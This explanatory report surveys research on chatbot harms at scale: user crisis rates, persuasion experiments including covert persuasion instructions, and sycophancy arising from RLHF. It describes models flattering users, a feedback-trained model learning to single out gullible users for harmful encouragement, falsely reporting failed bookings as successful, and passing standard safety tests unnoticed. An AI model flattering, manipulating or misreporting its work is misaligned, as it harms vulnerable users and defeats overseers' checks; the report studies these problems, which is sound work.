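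All these rates measure potential. A transcript shows that Claude wrote a break-up message, but not whether the user sent it or whether it expressed what they felt. So the researchers also searched for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user reporting that they had sent the message and that "it wasn't me". They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent, and none for value judgements. That is about one in ten of the cases with at least moderate potential for beliefs, and one in fifty for actions. The researchers think these figures are probably a lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude. That is plausible, but the model that searched for the signs could also have flagged some conversations wrongly, which would make the figures too high.

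Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at their rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort a user's beliefs. This assumes that another company's chatbot and its users behave like Claude and its users, which the researchers doubt. The figure also counts conversations, and it is hard to work out how many people they represent. If every conversation carried the same independent risk of 1 in 1,300, someone with 50 conversations a year would have a 4 per cent chance of at least one such conversation, and someone with 1,000 would have a 54 per cent chance. In reality, a programmer may have thousands of conversations without any of this kind, while one person with a delusion may account for dozens of the day's cases.

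### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI has published per-user estimates, which fit the formula better. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, these rates meant 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. With 1.2 billion users, the same rates would give 840,000 and 1.8 million. The groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates might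 change materially as its methods and users changed.

We also can't work out a yearly total from a weekly figure alone. The annual number would be 1.8 million if the same people expressed suicidal intentions every week, and over 90 million if they were different people each week. The actual number must be somewhere in between, and a small group in lasting crisis needs a different response from a large group passing through a bad week.

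Rare conditions are also hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases, a problem OpenAI compares to medical screening. Suppose 100 people in a million have a condition, and a test finds all of them but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. It will flag about 1,100 people, of whom only 100 are ill. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases, and it did not publish how many of the people it counted were wrongly flagged.

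Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and any service used by a billion people will have many users who suffer from them. Someone may open ChatGPT because they are already in crisis, and the conversation may make things worse, calm them down or change nothing. Attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, since nobody could feel it if ChatGPT did not exist. Whether that attachment does harm depends on what it displaces, and researchers have begun to test this in trials on dependence.

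ChatGPT's replies to people in distress would be better evidence of harm than the number of such people. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent across these areas. But it gave no starting rate for ordinary use, so outsiders cannot work out how many people still received a bad reply. In a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide, the updated model met the standard 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. The standard is open to dispute, because the clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

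JCOTS notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. OpenAI's estimates are far larger, but the figures don't conflict. Journalists find cases that a relative, a lawyer or the user brings to light, and they can trace what the chatbot wrote in the weeks before. Some of these cases are therefore strong evidence that a conversation can contribute to a crisis, but they are of little use for estimating how often this happens.

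### One fault, many private failures

A change to a model can affect all its users at once because they share the same weights. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering.

Shared faults change the pattern of harm even when the average stays the same. If each of 1.2 billion users runs an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 every week, the weekly total will almost never differ from 120,000 by much more than 1,000. If the harm instead comes only from a bad update that occurs one week in a hundred and harms one user in a hundred, the long-run average is still 120,000 a week. But all 12 million people are harmed in the week of the bad update, so a company that checked its chatbot in a typical week would find nothing wrong.

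A single correction to a chatbot can also protect every user within days, whereas a school district that discovers an error in its formula still has to find the teachers it dismissed and decide what it owes them. But correcting the chatbot does not undo what people have already done on its advice, and the company may not know whom to contact.

One fault in a model can produce failures that look unrelated. A model that agrees too readily may assure one user that his colleagues are plotting against him and another that her boyfriend is a narcissist. Neither user has any reason to connect their experience with the other's, and a stranger who read one of the replies might not object to it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer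 is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation.

Harm may also be concentrated in a small part of the public. If 120,000 of 1.2 billion users come to harm and all of them belong to the most vulnerable 1 per cent, the risk is 1 in 100 in that group and zero for everyone else, so the average of 1 in 10,000 describes neither group. The Claude study suggests some such concentration. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and the potential for distortion was generally higher the more vulnerable, attached or dependent the user appeared. These are correlations within single conversations, so they cannot show how much of the harm falls on a few people. Li and colleagues caution that splitting users into many subgroups to find those at risk can also turn up differences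 that are due to chance, unless the study is well designed.

### Benefits scale too

Defenders of chatbots can use the same formula to estimate benefits. If one user in 100 gets help they need in a given week, such as understanding a medical letter or getting through a difficult night, that is 12 million people, compared with the 120,000 in the first example. Anthropic believes that the vast majority of AI use is beneficial, and most of the conversations in its sample showed no meaningful potential for disempowerment.

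A large number of people harmed does not by itself show that a chatbot does more harm than good. But subtracting the number of people harmed from the number helped would give a suicide the same weight as a well-drafted letter, and it would treat help for one person as making up for harm to another.

The number of people who get worse after talking to a chatbot is more informative when compared with the number who would have got worse without it. If 100,000 people in crisis talk to a chatbot, 900 of them might get worse when 1,000 would have done so without it. Newspapers could then report that 900 people deteriorated after talking to a chatbot, although the total had fallen by 100. If a more careful version would have reduced the number to 600, the chatbot's maker could truthfully claim to have helped, but 300 more people would have got worse than with the careful version.

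## Persuasion, and how much personal data adds to it

Chatbots can change people's minds, but they might persuade just as well without knowing anything about the person. An effect found among people whom researchers paid to argue with a chatbot might also hardly arise among people who use one to plan dinner. There are therefore three separate questions: whether chatbots persuade, whether personal data makes them more persuasive, and whether this happens in ordinary use.

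### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the subject. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

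*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and people (effect size 0.02). Results varied a lot between studies, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have improved since then, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders, including at getting people to donate real money.

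However, moving a slider to report an opinion is easier than acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, which found an effect of 19.7 percentage points on whether people signed real petitions. The experiments found no correlation between a model's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour, so an experiment that measures only opinions is a poor guide to what people will do.

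### The dispute over microtargeting

Microtargeting means tailoring a message to an individual or a small group to make it more persuasive. It can work only if different people respond to different arguments, and researchers were already debating how much people differ in this way long before chatbots existed. Language models revived the debate because they can write a separate message for every recipient at almost no cost. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) provided early evidence for microtargeting, reporting that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or values influenced their attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

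The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to use these details to choose convincing arguments.

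The most widely reported result was that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 per cent compared with a human opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An 81.2 per cent increase means that, leaving ties aside, the personalised model was more persuasive than the human 64.4 per cent of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

But this compares GPT-4 with data to a human without data, so it mixes the effect of the machine with the effect of the information. GPT-4 without data raised the odds by 21.9 per cent over the same human opponents, a difference that could be due to chance. The contribution of the data is the ratio between the two results:

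1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487, or 48.7 per cent higher odds

The original article called this difference statistically significant because of a calculation error. According to the *Author Correction* that Salvi and colleagues published in September 2026, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.9 per cent lower odds to 127.6 per cent higher, with a P value of 0.07. In standard deviations, the estimate is a d of about 0.22, with a range from roughly zero to 0.45. With only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the experiment was too small to show whether the personal data helped a good deal or not at all. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who did not.

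Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a much smaller effect. Their simplest form of personalisation gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. More elaborate versions trained models on such material together with nine demographic and political details, or used a second model, trained on the same data, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than other changes did, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

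| Change to the model | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods together | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted from the trend) | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.32 |
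| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Personal data thus accounts for less than a twentieth of the 9.4 points. The extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27 per cent. Both worked largely by getting the model to make more checkable claims, but those claims became less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product rather than the reason it was persuasive, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Someone worried about political chatbots therefore has more reason to ask how a company trained its model than what data the company holds about voters.

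Even the untailored models read what each participant typed and could answer that person's objections, so the 0.43 points measure only what extra information adds to a conversation that already responds to the individual. That information came from a short questionnaire, not months of stored chats.

Some earlier studies probably overestimated how much personal data adds to persuasion, because every participant received tailored arguments. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes one research team that looked back over three experiments and identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When the team included an untailored chatbot in a fourth experiment, it found no significant difference between the tailored and untailored chatbots.

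In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) also found that training matters. Among 835 Americans, a small model with additional training on persuasive arguments changed attitudes more than the same model without it (d = 0.30). Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader did no better than a neutral text, but the experiment had no untailored GPT-4 text, so it cannot show what effect the tailoring had.

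### Stocks, floods and ten cents for charity

The clearest evidence for the effect of personal data comes from financial advice, perhaps because people's circumstances and priorities are good reasons to prefer one investment to another, whereas their age or party affiliation is not much of a reason to favour school uniforms. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three real but anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot always used the same evidence, but for half of the participants it framed its arguments around their demographic details and values. This raised the share who changed their ranking to 59 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of the other participants. Matching the chatbot's manner to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

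On a scale that counts how many places the stocks moved, tailoring increased the total change by 0.70 and the movement towards the chatbot's ranking by 0.50, so some of the additional changes did not bring participants closer to the chatbot's ranking. Participants noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate the chatbot as any more correct or trustworthy, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the effect.

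The researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in advance, without regard to the participant, and the chatbot then found reasons why it suited that person's life. If assigned the opposite ranking, it would have found reasons for that one. Good financial advice is based on the client's situation, but the chatbot used the participant's situation only to argue for a ranking that had already been chosen. Participants did not know this until afterwards.

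Yazan and colleagues found the reverse in an experiment with 407 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented city, Harborview, whose experts wanted to set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated. Mentioning the participant's job or hobby, and drawing analogies from it, made the chatbot about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A warm tone with praise and emojis reduced its persuasiveness by a similar amount. With both, the chatbot was about as persuasive as with neither. In all four groups, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

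Personal data seems to help persuasion most when it bears on the decision itself, which may explain why these two experiments appear to contradict each other. Using soup to explain flood barriers to a cook adds nothing about the budget, and may even suggest that someone is trying to win them over. But telling investors that a stock fits their priorities gives them what looks like a reason to choose it. Two experiments with different models, countries and tasks cannot establish this explanation.

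Results on charitable giving are mixed as well. In two studies with 658 and 642 Americans, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed each participant six appeals for cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. People or GPT-4.5 wrote the appeals, which were either general or tailored to one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailored appeals did not raise significantly more than general ones in the first study. In the second, tailored appeals received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus and general ones 11.1 per cent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent (d = 0.12).

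That gain combines the results for appeals written by people and by the model. The second study reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first but had new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. Readers in neither study found the model's tailored posts more persuasive than its general ones, so the combined gain is weak evidence that tailoring by AI raises more money. Posts aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse, especially when the model had written them. A chatbot that has stored a false note about a user may therefore be less persuasive than one that has stored nothing.

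### Heart rate and pupils

A chatbot can also adapt to signals the user never types. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two conversations, the model received the measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning it. The participants did not learn until after the second conversation that the chatbot could read these signals.

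While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of those with sensing and 26 per cent of those without. After disclosure, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the change.

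These differences are large, but the sample was very small, and the body signals may not have caused them. Switching off the sensing also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which might be more persuasive regardless of the listener's body signals. A fairer test would give the model the same instructions but another person's measurements. If the effect remained, the chatbot's manner would explain it better than the sensor data.

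### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these studies the researchers arranged the persuasive message or conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to persuade. They gave it the usual features, such as web search and voice, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it through paid tasks, such as planning trips. Those who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences.

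In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot that had a confidential instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation had already turned to a related topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. Another 1,106 used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

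The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be easy to argue about without users noticing. Few people hold firm views on it, and it connects with everyday worries about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen. By the end, 60 per cent of the group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, and these conversations made up about 3.4 per cent of the group's total.

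Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a five-point scale, these shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 points. When the researchers treated one of the survey questions as a yes-or-no vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the overt conversation changed the result by 21 percentage points and covert persuasion changed it by 1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

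The experiment does not measure how much personal data adds to persuasion. The covert chatbot needed to know each person's opinion to oppose it, and the experiment had no comparison group in which the chatbot argued without that knowledge.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Because 40 per cent of the covert group never came across the subject, the average of 0.034 SD understates the effect on those who did. If the instruction had no effect on the others, then:

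average effect = share exposed × effect per exposed person

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This calculation assumes that the instruction could change someone's opinion only through a conversation that mentioned basic income. It also assumes that the other groups' chatbots did not make the same arguments, and that the 60 per cent figure for the whole covert group also holds for the four-fifths who answered the final survey. It counts any mention as exposure, even one that barely took a side.

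Velez and colleagues used a stricter count and found that the instruction led to a 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had a conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side. Their estimate is therefore slightly higher, at 0.068 SD per exposed person, with a range from zero to 0.136. Both figures describe people who happened to bring up suitable topics, and others might have reacted differently.

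Rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. If each exposed person had moved as far as people did after the overt conversation, the average shift would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 SD. The actual average was less than a sixth of that. Many people never heard the argument, which accounts for a factor of 1.7, and it had little effect on those who did, which accounts for a factor of about 6.

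For one thing, the covert messages were much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats suggested few, but their views moved no further.

Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because participants gave their opinion straight after it, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by then. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated covert effect per exposed person was 0.14 SD. These people were not randomly selected, so the figure is only suggestive. If the overt effect faded as Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, it would also fall to about 0.14 SD within a month.

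A hidden instruction can work if something gets people to talk about the subject at length, so secrecy itself was not the obstacle. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and too small to detect after nine weeks.

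### Beyond one policy and two months

Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue than basic income, because opinions are firmer and the subject comes up less often. Abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations on their platform and economic problems in 1.8 per cent. But people constantly ask chatbots about their own money, health and relationships, so a chatbot could steer them on these subjects without waiting for an opening. The stock experiment suggests that personal data also makes more difference in such decisions. The basic income result therefore gives little reassurance about private matters, or about purchases, which companies have a more obvious motive to influence.

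The effect on a few vulnerable people could also be much larger than the average of 0.034 SD. Participants who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved more than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be chance. Registered voters who agree to take part in a study are also poorly representative of people in a mental-health crisis or people whose main confidant is a chatbot.

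The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up, but eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with one assistant. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

Small effects could still decide a close election. Suppose a million people vote, 300,000 of them use the same chatbot, and it moves 1 per cent of those users from one side to the other. Those 3,000 people would change the margin by 6,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. Some elections are closer than that. But the 1 per cent is an estimate for an obscure policy, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and voters usually have firmer views about candidates. The company would also have to push everyone in the same direction, and many users would already be on its side.

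A provider could also promote a view openly. In May 2025 Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people soon noticed. Velez and colleagues argue that users would abandon a chatbot that lectured them. Even when the persuasion in their experiment was covert, users said in a survey that they found the chatbot slightly more biased, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to go on using it. But they sent about as many messages as the control group, so the experiment does not show that anyone left.

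A company that cared more about the outcome than about its reputation might accept that drawback, especially if its users had few alternatives. It could also train the model to persuade, which would be a stronger tool than a hidden paragraph of instructions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, such training worked better than personal data. The company would not need a way to raise politics with users who ask for political advice themselves, though such users are rare so far. In the last week of September 2026, according to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a recommendation on how to vote.

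## Training for approval: flattery, false beliefs and commercial steering

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user more than the facts support. It can result from ordinary training, even if nobody has instructed the model to behave this way. It can occur on any subject where the user expresses an opinion, whereas a chatbot with a covert political aim can only pursue it when a suitable subject comes up.

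### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Once a model can produce fluent text, companies refine it, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score replies, and the company adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when this training makes a chatbot more sycophantic.

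Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cured their cold and asks whether to take them again next time. One reply agrees. The other explains that antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. Out of 100 raters, 60 prefer the agreeable reply and 40 the accurate one. In the usual statistical model, the chance that one reply beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

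chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores reproduce the 60–40 split only if the agreeable reply gets 0.41 points (the natural logarithm of 60/40) more than the accurate one, for example 1.41 against 1.00.

Training then turns this gap in scores into behaviour. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the result for this example is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (60/40)^β

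Here β stands for how hard the training pushes the model towards high scores and away from its earlier behaviour. If the model agreed with the user 20 per cent of the time before training, it agrees 27 per cent of the time when β is 1, 65 per cent when β is 5 and 94 per cent when β is 10, even though the raters were fairly evenly split. The training amplifies whichever preference most raters hold, so if 60 of them had preferred the accurate reply, a β of 5 would have cut agreement to 3 per cent.

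A company can get a similar effect without changing the model by generating several replies and showing the user only the one with the highest score. If each reply has a 20 per cent chance of being agreeable and agreeable replies always score higher, picking the top-scoring reply out of four raises the chance that the user sees an agreeable one to 59 per cent.

Sycophancy grows most on questions where the model already gives inconsistent answers. If the model had agreed about antibiotics only once in 1,000 times before this stage, a β of 5 would still leave the rate below 1 per cent. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising, which in this example is the 0.41 points that the agreeable reply gained. But a chatbot should agree with users who are right, so somebody has to decide when to apply the penalty, which is easy for antibiotics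 and much harder for a quarrel between sisters.

### Do raters really prefer flattery?

The example assumes that raters lean towards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), tested this assumption in three public collections of human ratings. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved that endorsement.

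The preference for agreeable replies was weak. In a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, and the two replies were equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement concerned true claims. However, where users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

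Who does the rating therefore matters a good deal. It may also matter that Arena voters are real users of the site, although the collections differ in subject matter too. Even ratings that reward agreement for good reasons could teach a model to agree whether or not agreement is warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the human ratings, so they could not test this.

The researchers trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human raters, as companies increasingly do. Another model had written the judge's marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained on criteria of this kind agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared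 with 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposite criteria. The gap was only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps, and it was still growing when training ended. The researchers had deliberately picked 20 values likely to cause trouble. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can teach flattery, but not how often they do.

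### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This had already gone wrong in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

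OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, gave an early assessment that blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish a test that retrained the model with one change removed at a time, so the thumbs-up explanation is plausible, but the episode does not prove it.

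OpenAI's safety checks also failed to stop the launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured user approval, which the model had learned to win. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the user data. It has since promised to add such a test and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when evaluation and trial results are good.

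### Learning whom to manipulate

When a chatbot flatters everyone, people eventually notice, as they did within days in April 2025. A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user feedback can also produce targeted manipulation, which is much harder to spot.

Researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, but the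 user could not see the failure. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the harmful behaviour and telling users that the failed bookings had gone through.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most users give sensible feedback and left a minority who approved of harmful encouragement. The minority's background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Other cues in the descriptions worked as well as gullibility did.

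If the model misbehaves in 90 per cent of its conversations with that 2 per cent of users and never with anyone else, its overall rate of misbehaviour is only 1.8 per cent. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the model trained with 2 per cent of such users and the original model. The model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem either, since it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

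The obvious remedies helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to discourage people from taking the trip, for example by questioning the weather at their destination, so that the failed booking never came up.

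These results came from simulated users, whose feedback the researchers had designed to be exploitable. Later evidence from real products partly supports the argument. The GPT-4o update suggests that users' ratings can push a commercial model towards flattery, and Anthropic's data on Claude showed that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices. Neither shows a commercial chatbot learning to single out vulnerable people. But stored memories, which can record a user's fears, would give a model the cues it needed to do so. The harm would then come from how the model had learned to use those cues, so a user who inspected the memories would find nothing wrong with them.

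### Taking sides in a quarrel

Flattery does some harm to people who are neither gullible nor ill. The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. In response to requests for advice and accounts of misconduct, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

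One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. That rate applies only to such posts, not to disputes in general. When users described harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47 per cent of them, not counting replies that took no clear position.

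Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had blamed the person asking but GPT-4o had sided with them. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to either affirm or criticise their behaviour. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

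| Experiment | Participants | Effect of affirming replies on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, in the live conversation, which is closest to ordinary use. Willingness to repair fell by about 10 per cent there. Of the participants who had read criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirmation. This may be partly because the affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

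People gave 9 to 15 per cent higher quality ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model more and, in the first and third experiments, were 13 per cent more inclined to come back with similar questions. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered their trust, but neither the label nor a machine-like tone weakened the reply's influence on their judgement. A warning label or a more impersonal tone would therefore probably not solve the problem.

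Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. In the third experiment, some participants may also have been right about their conflict, in which case the chatbot was correct to affirm them. The researchers measured intentions straight after one exchange, though a three-week trial that Li and colleagues cite also found effects on how people sought advice.

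None of this required stored information about the participants, because an affirming chatbot needed only one party's account of the quarrel.

### What a profile adds, and what a long conversation adds

Personal data can make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 3,298 messages, each of which invited agreement with a doubtful claim and fitted one of 953 imaginary people. They sent every message to 14 models, first without context and then after a one-paragraph profile of the user, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), or both.

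| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different user | little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation containing personal material, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |

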